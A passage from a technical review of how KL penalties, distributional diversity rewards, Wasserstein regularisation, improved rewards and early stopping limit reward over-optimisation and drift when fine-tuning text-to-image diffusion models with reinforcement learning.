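This is the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of β/K. They call the effect accumulated tilting. Take the earlier example of a rewarded artefact in 0.1% of the reference model's images. With β = 0.5 and a new reference after every stage, the artefact takes over in five stages:

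| Stage | Share of artefacts | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.43 |

A frozen reference model would have kept the artefact at 0.7%. The stages' KL divergences add up to only 0.97 nats, but the KL from the original model is 6.43 nats. This can happen because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A developer who watched only the penalty would see small values at every stage and a drop at the last.

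Real training rarely reaches the optimum at each stage, and the effect builds up more slowly when the reference is a slow average of past models. Still, experiments show drift of this kind. When Zhu and colleagues let CRD's moving reference follow the model quickly, training on the OCR reward went faster, but the KL from the original model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. A slower reference avoided this.

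GARDO resets its reference model during training, which can undo the effect of penalising suspect images. If the model has learned to make banners before a reset, the new reference makes them too, and the penalty on them disappears. The developers don't report how far their models ended up from the original. Between steps 600 and 1,400 of the OCR run, there were at least eight resets, and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0. These losses are small, but reward rose by only 0.04, and the run doesn't show where the losses would stop.

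Li and colleagues measured total drift directly while training SD3.5-M on GenEval without guidance. Their methods train the network towards

$$v_{\text{anchor}}+A\,(v_{\text{data}}-v_{\text{old}}),$$

where, as in RAM, $A$ is the image's advantage, $v_{\text{data}}$ its true velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of a recent copy of the network. With that recent copy as the anchor, the reward reached 0.98. The squared difference from the original network's predictions grew 4.4-fold over the period they measured, to 0.15. With the original network as a frozen anchor, the difference stayed below 0.0005, but the reward stalled at about 0.25.

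Multiplying the advantage by 100, as RAM does, allowed the reward to rise in the frozen-anchor runs. It peaked at 0.977 in one version and 0.961 in another, then collapsed to zero in both. Li and colleagues conclude that a frozen anchor had no safe setting in their tests. Passaro and colleagues' GenEval runs with RAM succeeded, but the team kept the first checkpoint that reached the target, so a later collapse can't be ruled out.

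This evidence counts against building the frozen model into the target of every update, but not against adding a separate penalty for total drift. Cao and colleagues recommend separating the two. Many fast methods add a moving anchor to keep training stable on below-average images. Training pushes the network's prediction away from such an image, and without an anchor the push grows as the prediction moves away. But if the anchor applies to every image, it also weakens the lesson from good ones. For an above-average image with advantage $a$ and an anchor of weight ω, the best prediction is

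$$\frac{a\,v_{\text{data}}+\omega\,v_{\text{anchor}}}{a+\omega},$$

which is only halfway to the good image if $a=\omega$.

Cao and colleagues apply the moving anchor only to below-average images, where it keeps the push away from them constant, and let the model learn from good images at full strength. They point out that this anchor steadies each update but does not limit long-run drift, so they add a penalty relative to the frozen, guided reference model for every image. On SD3.5-M, they report a better balance between reward and image quality for composition, text rendering and human preference. The gains remained when they turned guidance off in training.

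## Can the penalty act on the generated images themselves?

A penalty can act on the generated images if training turns it into a score for each image. Passaro and colleagues do this with distributional functional rewards (DFR), used alongside the KL penalty. In their tests on SD3.5-M, models trained with DFR were more diverse than models trained to the same reward with the KL penalty alone, and some also drifted less. But the added score preserves only the properties it measures and can also hinder useful corrections.

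### From a penalty on the whole output to a score for each image

Diversity is a property of a set of images, but reward training needs a number for each image. The first variation of a penalty on the whole distribution provides this number. It is the rate at which the penalty would change if the model generated that image slightly more often and all others slightly less often.

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's images for the prompt "a cat" are photographs, the rest are drawings, and the penalty is $(s-0.5)^2$. At 90% photographs, the penalty rises at a rate of $2(0.9-0.5)=0.8$ as probability moves from drawings to photographs. If the penalty has weight λ, each photograph therefore loses 0.8λ of reward relative to a drawing. This deduction is 0.2λ at 60% photographs and zero at 50%.

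For a general penalty $\mathcal R(p)$ on the model's distribution $p$, DFR maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\mathcal R(p)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

and gives each image the effective reward

$$r_{\text{eff}}(x;p)=r(x)-\lambda\,\frac{\delta\mathcal R}{\delta p}(p,x),$$

where the fraction denotes the first variation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty is

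$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal R(p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[\frac{\delta\mathcal R}{\delta p}(p_\theta,x)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

This has the same form as the policy gradient for an ordinary reward. The training code can therefore treat the score as a plain number, without backpropagating through the networks that compute it.

The optimum is again a reweighted reference model:

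$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r_{\text{eff}}(x;p^*)/\beta}.$$

Here $p^*$ appears on both sides, because an image's score depends on what else the model generates. This counteracts collapse, because the best image's score can fall as it becomes more common, whereas with a fixed reward and no KL penalty it stays the best however often the model repeats it. If photographs get a reward of 1, drawings get 0 and λ = 2, the cat objective without a KL penalty is $s-2(s-0.5)^2$, which is highest at 75% photographs. At that point the deduction for a photograph is 1, which cancels its higher reward.

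In the experiments, the model generated 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step. The code subtracted the prompt's average extra score from each image's extra score, multiplied the result by λ, and added it to the image's normalised task reward. The rest of the RAM algorithm, including its velocity penalty, stayed the same.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The first version of DFR uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions through average distances between samples. With $\rho(x,y)=\|x-y\|^b$ for an exponent $b$ between 0 and 2,

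$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,y)]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,x')]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho(y,y')],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the fine-tuned model and $y$ and $y'$ from the reference model. The score for an image $x$ is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}[\rho(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(x,y)].$$

The first term rewards distance between the fine-tuned model's images, and the second penalises their distance from the reference model's images.

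Suppose each image is a single number, the reference samples are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the fine-tuned model generates 1, 5, 5, 5 and 12. With $b=1$, the scores are:

| Generated point | Average distance to the other generated points (pushes apart) | Average distance to the reference points (pulls back) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 5 (each of three) | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

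The average score in the group is 0.6, so training makes the point at 1 more likely and the others less likely. The point at 12 is furthest from the other generated points, but it is also far from the reference, which lowers its score more than its distance from the other points raises it.

Passaro and colleagues use $b=1.75$ and eight reference images per prompt, and measure distances between SD3.5-M's own latents, which requires no other network. This is a crude way to compare images because latents encode position as well as content. The same zebra in another part of the frame can count as a large difference.

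MMD also weighs changes differently from KL divergence. In the earlier Gaussian example, shifting every latent coordinate by 1% of its standard deviation produced a larger KL divergence than losing 999 in every 1,000 of the reference model's images. With $b=1.75$, the squared MMD for that shift is roughly 11,000 times smaller than for a model that repeats one typical image. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, whereas each coordinate adds to the KL divergence of the shift.

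### Fréchet distance and DreamSim diversity

The Fréchet version compares the averages and spreads of image features. For a single feature $f$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its score simplifies to

$$r_{\text{FD}}(x)=-2(\mu_p-\mu_{\text{ref}})\,f-\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_p}\Big)(f-\mu_p)^2 .$$

Suppose the feature $f$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 under the reference model, but mean 1 and standard deviation 1 after fine-tuning. The score is then $-2f+(f-1)^2$, which is 6 for an image with $f=-1$, 1 for an image with $f=0$ and −3 for an image with $f=2$. The first term moves the average back towards 0. The second rewards images far from the current average, because the spread has become too small. If the spread were too large, the second term would favour images close to the average.

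This version takes features from three pretrained networks. The code pools the statistics over prompts and training steps because 24 images are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. With the pooled covariance, the penalty is no longer convex, so the objective may have more than one optimum.

In the DreamSim version, an image's score is its average DreamSim distance from the other images for the same prompt, up to a constant. This score only rewards distance between images, so it would favour the outlier at 12 in the example above. The task reward and the KL penalty therefore have to discourage strange images.

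### Results at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues compared these versions with the KL-only runs described earlier, at the same target rewards. For each target, the table shows the KL-only setting with the highest diversity. FID again measures drift from the original model.

| Target reward | Method | β | FID | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 0.95 | KL only | 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
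| | DFR with MMD | 2 | 111 | 0.200 |
| | DFR with Fréchet distance | 2 | 111 | 0.199 |
| | DFR with DreamSim | 2 | 115 | 0.218 |
| GenEval, 0.96 | KL only | 2 | 120 | 0.174 |
| | DFR with MMD | 2 | 111 | 0.196 |
| | DFR with Fréchet distance | 2 | 112 | 0.193 |
| | DFR with DreamSim | 2 | 114 | 0.225 |
| OCR, 0.96 | KL only | 5 | 137 | 0.192 |
| | DFR with MMD | 4 | 125 | 0.197 |
| | DFR with Fréchet distance | 4 | 121 | 0.213 |
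| | DFR with DreamSim | 5 | 136 | 0.224 |

The clearest comparison is at GenEval 0.96, where every method used β = 2. All three versions had lower FID and higher diversity than the KL-only runs, and since β was the same, the improvement must come from the added score. The DreamSim version's diversity was 29% higher, but still only about three quarters of the original model's 0.302.

At GenEval 0.95, the differences in FID are within the variation between each method's three runs, and only the gain in diversity is clear. On the OCR task, the MMD and Fréchet versions reduced drift most, while the DreamSim version increased diversity by 17% and left FID almost unchanged. This fits their formulas, since only the MMD and Fréchet versions compare the generated images with the reference model's.

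MMD on latents worked almost as well as the Fréchet distance, which uses three networks. Both limited drift equally well, and the MMD version produced less diverse images only on the OCR task. The gains were smaller on DrawBench, whose prompts differ from those in training. At a GenEval score of 0.96, DrawBench diversity was 0.213 with KL only and between 0.221 and 0.240 with DFR.

The extra score adds 3–9% to the time per training step, with MMD adding the most. The models also needed more steps, so DFR took 35–62% longer than KL-only runs at the same β to reach GenEval 0.95 or the OCR target, except for the DreamSim version on OCR, which took about the same time. Raising β to reduce drift would also add much of this extra time. On GenEval, the MMD version took only 7% longer than the KL-only runs at β = 3.

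DFR adds a second coefficient, λ, which Passaro and colleagues say developers must tune together with β. For the MMD version, λ was 0.55 on GenEval and 1.5 on OCR.

### What the reference model passes on

Every DFR run kept the KL penalty, so the experiments show that a distributional score can supplement the penalty but don't test whether the score can replace it.

The MMD and Fréchet versions preserve the reference model's biases as well as its variety. In the earlier example of a rare artefact, the optimum under a KL penalty alone at β = 0.1 contained about 96% artefacts. If the distance between two images is 0 when they are of the same kind and 1 otherwise, adding the MMD score with λ = 1 lowers this share to about 22%, because each artefact loses more reward as artefacts become common.

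The score also limits the rare images to 22% if they are the flowers that a user wants for "Four roses". It has little effect on an artefact that barely changes the measured distances. The DreamSim version has no term that favours whiskey over flowers, but it would reward a mixture of the two even if every user wanted flowers.

### Can the diversity figures be trusted?

A model trained to increase a measure of variety may do so in ways that people wouldn't recognise as variety. Passaro and colleagues therefore exclude results from the networks used in training and from closely related ones. DreamSim has two branches, one based on the DINO network and the other on OpenCLIP. The DreamSim version of DFR trains on the DINO branch, and the table above reports results from the OpenCLIP branch.

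The two branches give opposite results for the OCR models trained with this version. Diversity on the OCR prompts rose from 0.307 in the original model to 0.355 when measured with the DINO branch, but fell from 0.258 to 0.224 when measured with the OpenCLIP branch. Someone who looked only at the DINO measure, which was used in training, would conclude that the fine-tuned model was more varied than the original.

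The OpenCLIP branch isn't fully independent either, because both branches learn from human judgements of visual similarity. The Fréchet version has a similar weakness, because training and testing use different networks but the same Fréchet distance, which compares averages and spreads. The MMD version provides the most independent evidence, since its training never uses the test networks or their distance formulas. Its gains in diversity were smaller, but at GenEval 0.96 it improved both FID and diversity. Asking people to compare whole sets of images blind would be a stronger test.

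### A diversity reward from another starting point

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues propose DRIFT, which also rewards images for differing from others in their group, as measured by squared DreamSim distances. Passaro and colleagues show that, after centring, this reward is exactly twice their DreamSim score, apart from DRIFT's clipping and separate normalisation.

The two papers justify the reward differently. DRIFT gives each denoising step a bonus equal to the change in diversity $d$ during that step. With discount factor γ, the bonuses over a whole trajectory add up to $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, which depends only on the finished image. Liu and colleagues cite a classical result on such bonuses, called potential-based reward shaping, to argue that they don't change which policy is optimal.

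That result requires the final term to be the same for every outcome, but here it differs between images. Suppose one image has a reward of 1 and a diversity of 0, while another has a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5. With γ = 1 and a diversity weight of 1, the totals are 1 and 1.4, so the bonus reverses their order. DFR argues more convincingly that a diversity reward can favour a more varied optimum because it changes the objective.

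Liu and colleagues clip DRIFT's diversity reward because noisy or poor images can score highly on diversity by looking unlike everything else. GARDO addresses the same problem by giving its diversity bonus only to images with above-average rewards.

In the next table, both fine-tuning methods use PickScore as the reward, which the paper scales to between 0 and 1. The DreamSim values are on a different scale from those above.

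| Model | Method | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | Original | 0.27 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO with KL | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 43.7 | 0.295 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 44.9 | 0.297 |
| SD3.5-M | Original | 0.17 | 0.647 | 0.213 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO with KL | 0.74 | 0.401 | 0.109 | 39.1 | 0.083 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 44.0 | 0.172 |

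On SD1.5, DRIFT's images were 37% more diverse than the KL-penalised model's according to DreamSim, the measure DRIFT trains on. Their CLIP diversity was 30% higher, but their Vendi score was only 3% higher and their recall 1% higher. On SD3.5-M, DRIFT scored at least 12% higher on all four measures, which is better evidence of a real gain. DRIFT also reached higher rewards on both models, so its diversity advantage at equal reward may be larger.

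The diversity reward is only partly responsible for DRIFT's results. DRIFT also trains on a subset of images with similar rewards and adds random noise to the prompt's numerical representation. In separate tests on SD1.5, the prompt noise alone raised diversity by 3–15% at equal reward, depending on the measure.

### Flow Density Control

*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) had already used first variations to fine-tune image models. Its method can optimise many properties of a distribution, such as its entropy or the average reward of its worst samples, and can replace the KL penalty with MMD, a Wasserstein distance or other measures.

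At each stage, the method calculates the first variation of the full objective for the current model and uses it as the reward in ordinary KL-regularised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then becomes the reference for the next stage. The full objective still penalises distance from the original model, which counters the drift that a moving reference would normally allow to build up.

If the objective is concave and training solves every stage exactly, the shortfall from the best possible value after $K$ stages is at most

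$$\frac{L-l}{K}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $L$ and $l$ describe how strongly the objective curves. Doubling the number of stages therefore halves this bound. For other objectives, De Santi and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, provided that the errors shrink fast enough.

Flow Density Control uses the gradient of the effective reward with respect to the image, so it can't directly use a reward that counts spelling mistakes. DFR uses only the reward's value, so it works with rewards of this kind.

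In a two-dimensional example, De Santi and colleagues used Flow Density Control to train a model on a reward that increased towards the top right, with a Wasserstein penalty that weighted vertical moves more heavily than horizontal ones. The model's samples moved mostly sideways and reached an average reward of 35.0. A model trained with adjoint matching and a KL penalty reached the same reward but ended up 4.67 from the original model by the same Wasserstein distance, compared with 1.95 for Flow Density Control.

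The only text-to-image test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the single prompt "A creative bridge design." It maximised entropy with a KL penalty and no image reward. On 100 images, the Vendi and CLIP scores were both higher than the original model's. The method can therefore increase variety for one prompt, but the test didn't compare KL divergence with an alternative. De Santi and colleagues leave open how much the choice of objective and distance helps in practice.

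### Wasserstein regularisation in practice

The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far samples must move to turn one distribution into another. Its square is the smallest possible average squared distance between paired samples. Unlike KL divergence, it depends on how different the images are, so a slight tint counts as a small change.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, apply this idea to flow models. They are a different team from the Fan and colleagues who introduced the KL penalty. Because the exact distance is impractical to compute, they prove the upper bound

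$$W_2^2(p_\theta,p_{\text{ref}})\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\big[\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2\big]\,dt,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the reference model's velocity can change from one noisy image to another.

Their training loss drops the factor $e^{2L}$ and penalises the average squared velocity difference, which is the ordinary velocity penalty with a constant time weight. Passaro and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they rewrite several methods in a common notation.

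The theorem still gives this penalty a useful justification, because the bound covers deterministic samplers, for which path KL is unusable. However, the bound can be very loose, since the factor $e^{2L}$ is about 22,000 at $L=5$. The bound also averages over noisy images that the model passes through during generation, while the training loss uses finished images with fresh noise added.

The penalty can be large even when the Wasserstein distance is zero. Let each image be a point in the plane, and let the reference model output its Gaussian starting noise unchanged. Suppose the fine-tuned model rotates every point by half a turn during generation. Both models produce the same distribution of images, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the average squared velocity difference is $2\pi^2\approx19.7$.

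Fan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and Stable Diffusion 3. The "W2 distance" plotted for the photograph test is the upper bound, which is essentially what the penalty reduces. The plot therefore shows that a stronger penalty brought the two networks' velocities closer together, not that the Wasserstein distance between their images fell by a similar amount. On Stable Diffusion 3, training without the penalty produced nearly identical images for a prompt, and adding the penalty restored visible variety. This supports using a velocity penalty, but it doesn't show that measuring the true Wasserstein distance would work better.

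## Can a better reward or earlier stopping replace the penalty?

A better reward can stop training from favouring faults that a KL penalty only discourages, and stopping early enough can limit the damage from the faults that remain. Neither fully replaces the penalty, because no reward is accurate for every image a model could learn to make, and even a perfect reward would not keep the images varied.

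A penalty suppresses faults and improvements alike, which is the argument for correcting the reward instead. In the earlier artefact example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of artefacts from 96% to 13%, but it would do the same to the flowers for "Four roses" if they were equally rare and equally rewarded. If β stays at 0.1 and a second scorer detects the artefact and lowers its reward from 1 to 0.5, the share of artefacts again falls to 13%, while the flowers still reach 96%.

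### What different rewards do to the images

Hong and colleagues (not the team behind MaPO) studied how the choice of reward affects the faults that appear. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a human-preference score, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures. Scores for composition and agreement with the prompt fell, and training began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.
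- Grounding DINO, an object detector, produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less realism and variety.
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt, had much the same effect as the detector.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still over-saturated.

All four rewards also led to structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in only 53% of pairs. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the LAION aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118.

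Combining rewards helps only if they miss different changes to an image. *ReDiF* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a fast image model to imitate a slower one, gives a mathematical reason. If an encoder reduces the 786,432 numbers in a 512-by-512 colour image to 1,024 features, the image can change slightly in at least 785,408 independent directions without affecting those features, to a first approximation. When several encoders' scores are added together, the only changes the total is certain to miss are those that every encoder misses. In ReDiF's tests, a reward with four encoders worked best.

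Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward to address a fault that the other rewards share. They prompt an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as an additional reward. They improved the wording of the prompt with an automatic procedure that repeatedly revised it in response to mistakes on about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the 202 pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing reward.

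The table shows realism scores from GPT-4o on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge. The two versions of Janus-Pro have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
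| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward increased realism in every case. The smaller model also became more realistic without it, so in GPT-4o's judgement the artefacts did not outweigh the other improvements. On the larger model, however, training with HPS or Grounding DINO alone reduced realism. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and the image model could exploit such mistakes if trained for longer.

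### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, keep the reward model but change the gradients that training takes from it. They compare over-optimisation to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a network's output. DRaFT and similar methods are exposed to this problem because they follow the reward's gradient. Kim and Sim therefore use the lowest reward that any small change $\delta$ to the image could produce:

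$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

Suppose one image scores 0.9 but can drop to 0.5 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.8 and stays at or above 0.75 after any such change. The first image has the higher ordinary reward, but the second has the higher smoothed reward.

Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. The code generates an image and calculates which small change to its pixels would lower the reward fastest.
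2. It calculates the same for the image model's weights, shifts the weights that way and generates the image again.
3. It adds the pixel change from step 1 to the new image and computes the reward's gradient there.
4. It uses this gradient to update the original, unshifted weights.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DrawBench prompts, DRaFT raised the training reward, HPSv2.1, from 24.0 to 25.6, but PickScore fell from 21.02 to 20.96. Smoothing raised HPSv2.1 further, to 26.7, and PickScore to 21.12, so the better PickScore did not come from weaker optimisation. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were smaller. With DRTune, a method similar to DRaFT, smoothing only brought PickScore back to the original model's level on one of the two prompt sets.

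Smoothing did not reliably limit drift. The FID between the fine-tuned and original models fell from 76 to 49 with one training method but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune. Kim and Sim report no measure of diversity among images from a single prompt. Like DRaFT, their method cannot directly use the OCR reward or GenEval.

They support their explanation by showing that, in one training set-up, PickScore and ImageReward tended to be lower when the reward was more sensitive to small changes (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). But quantities that all change as training proceeds can be correlated without one causing another.

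Gradient regularisation, a related method, has beaten a KL penalty on language models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two with early stopping. Gradient regularisation had the higher win rate for all three random seeds, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

### Balancing several rewards

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names two causes of over-optimisation. One is that training uses the same target for every prompt, although the highest reward a good image can earn differs between prompts. The other is that some reward models predict human preferences poorly. In the paper's test, CLIP agreed with people 60% of the time and HPS 73%, compared with 88% for both ICT and HP. ICT and HP come from the team's earlier work, as does part of the test data.

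The argument about targets needs a qualification. The loss that they criticise is

$$C-\sum_k w_k r_k(x),$$

where $C$ is the common target and $w_k$ is the weight of reward $r_k$. The constant $C$ does not affect the gradient, so giving each prompt its own constant would change nothing. The actual problem is that this loss keeps pushing rewards upwards, however high they already are. A loss based on the distance to a target stops pushing once an image reaches it.

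Ba and colleagues set such targets by generating 50 images per prompt before training and scoring each with all four rewards. They keep the Pareto front, the images that no other image beats on one reward while at least matching them on the rest. They then use optimal transport to pair new images with points on the front so that the total squared distance between their scores is small.

For example, suppose the front for two rewards contains the scores (0.9, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.7), and two new images score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5). Pairing them in that order gives a total squared distance of 0.07, while the opposite pairing gives 0.27. Training uses the first pairing because its distance is smaller, so it improves each image without trading one reward for the other.

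Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also checks the images for faults typical of each reward. If it finds them, training drops that reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the reported run, training dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. Once only ICT and HP remained stable, the targets came from better images in the current batch and could rise with training, so protection then depended mainly on the quality of those two rewards.

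On SD3.5-Turbo, 48% of the method's images beat the original model's on both ICT and HP, and 17% beat them on all four rewards. The best alternative, training on HP alone, reached 36% on ICT and HP. Human judges preferred the method's images to those from training on a weighted sum of the four rewards in 80% of comparisons, but to those from training on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a good reward and leaving out poor ones.

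### When to stop training

Trainers have relied on early stopping since DDPO, whose objective has no KL penalty. Black and colleagues left over-optimisation itself for future work.

In an idealised case, early stopping and a KL penalty are equivalent. Suppose every update multiplies each image's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the image's reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The updates accumulate as they do with a moving reference model, so after $k$ updates the model is the KL-regularised optimum for penalty weight $\beta=1/(k\eta)$. Stopping sooner is then equivalent to choosing a larger $\beta$. Real networks do not follow this path, because an update for one image also changes others. Early stopping can only select a checkpoint from a run, while a penalty changes which checkpoints the run produces. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that the penalty was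 not equivalent to stopping early.

Trainers cannot use the proxy reward to decide when to stop, because during over-optimisation it keeps rising while the images get worse. In ReDiF's experiments, the reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the images had stopped improving, and longer training produced artefacts that the reward did not penalise. The developers therefore set the length of training using FID on held-out data.

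A useful stopping signal has to measure something that training does not maximise, such as a separate preference score, human votes or the diffusion loss on fixed images. It also has to detect the fault that stopping is meant to prevent. In Passaro and colleagues' weakly penalised run, a trainer who watched only ImageReward would have kept training while diversity fell.

Ba and colleagues tested simple statistics on 50 images per checkpoint for one prompt. Experts saw faults caused by HPS from step 200, but neither the average rewards nor their standard deviations changed clearly at that point. The KL divergence of each reward's scores from a reference distribution did jump, from 9 to 20 for HPS, but it jumped for all four rewards and so did not identify the cause. By step 300 it had fallen back to between 5 and 6, so a trainer who checked only then would have missed the warning.

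### A direct comparison with a KL penalty

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) compares a penalty-free method with KL regularisation. The method starts by training only five of the 20 denoising steps, spread across the trajectory, and gradually adds more. During generation, it splits each trajectory into four branches, then drops unpromising branches and copies promising ones. The experiments fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIPScore as the reward.

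The next table compares three methods with a KL penalty, including Fan and colleagues' DPOK. B²-DiffuRL is a variant of DDPO that also uses branching. The original model has a reward of 0.357 and a diversity of 1.307.

| Method | Reward at diversity 1.285 | Diversity at reward 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.358 | 1.286 |
| B²-DiffuRL with KL | 0.365 | 1.278 |
| iADD with KL | 0.380 | 1.300 |

Neupane and colleagues write that iADD without KL did even better, but the comparison table does not include it. In a separate test on prompts about animals, iADD without KL had a reward of 0.383 and a diversity of 1.304 at its selected checkpoint. If both tests used the same prompts, removing the penalty hardly changed diversity. Removing it had a larger effect on the prompts where the original model did worst, with a success rate of 78% without KL and 56% with it.

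The DPOK figures are hard to reconcile, because one pairs a diversity of 1.286 with a reward of 0.38, while the table pairs almost the same diversity, 1.285, with a reward of 0.358. Variation between checkpoints might explain the gap. DPOK also lacks iADD's branching and gradual addition of steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

Another weakness is that the diversity measure pools 1,080 images from 45 prompts, so differences between prompts count as diversity. A model that repeated one image per prompt could still score well. The results show that a penalty-free method can outperform some penalised ones, but not that it preserves the variety a user would see for a single prompt.

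iADD took 7.4 GPU hours to reach a reward of 0.388, compared with 2.6 for DDPO. It also inherits the reward's mistakes. Neupane and colleagues report that CLIP may give a high score to cooked chicken beside a chessboard for the prompt "chicken playing chess".

### Why some limit on drift is still needed

Developers can correct only the faults they know about, and a reward model learns from a finite set of judgements. As training moves away from the images that people judged, the model may reach faults that no one has tested for. A KL penalty can limit these too. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives a simple bound for a reward that is either 0 or 1:

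$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}\le e^{1/\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

because $Z$ is at least 1. At β = 0.2, no kind of image can become more than 148 times as common at the optimum. A fault found in one of every 100,000 reference images would therefore stay below 0.15%, even if no one knew that it existed. At β = 0.1 the bound rises to 22%, so it protects well only if the penalty is fairly strong.

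A better reward also does not solve the problem of diversity. Jena and colleagues proved that if a fixed reward has a single best image, maximising that reward leads to copies of that image. ArtifactReward, smoothing and better targets change which images score well, but none of them rewards an image for being different from the others.

There is little evidence that a better reward or earlier stopping can replace the penalty. Neither Kim and Sim nor Ba and colleagues tested their method with a KL penalty or against one. Only Neupane and colleagues tested their method both with and without a penalty; Hong and colleagues report no such comparison. Even without a KL penalty, these methods limit drift by stopping after a set number of steps or, in Ba and colleagues' case, by returning to earlier checkpoints.

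Other experiments suggest that a penalty is still useful alongside several rewards. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once. A small penalty (β = 0.001) reduced early over-optimisation of the preference rewards and improved the final score on GenEval2, a newer test of composition, without lowering any individual reward. Zhu and colleagues added their reward-weighted penalty to DiffusionNFT and got fewer blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high.

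*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a velocity penalty clearly preserved more diversity but lowered prompt agreement and human-preference scores. The size of the drop depended strongly on the penalty coefficient.
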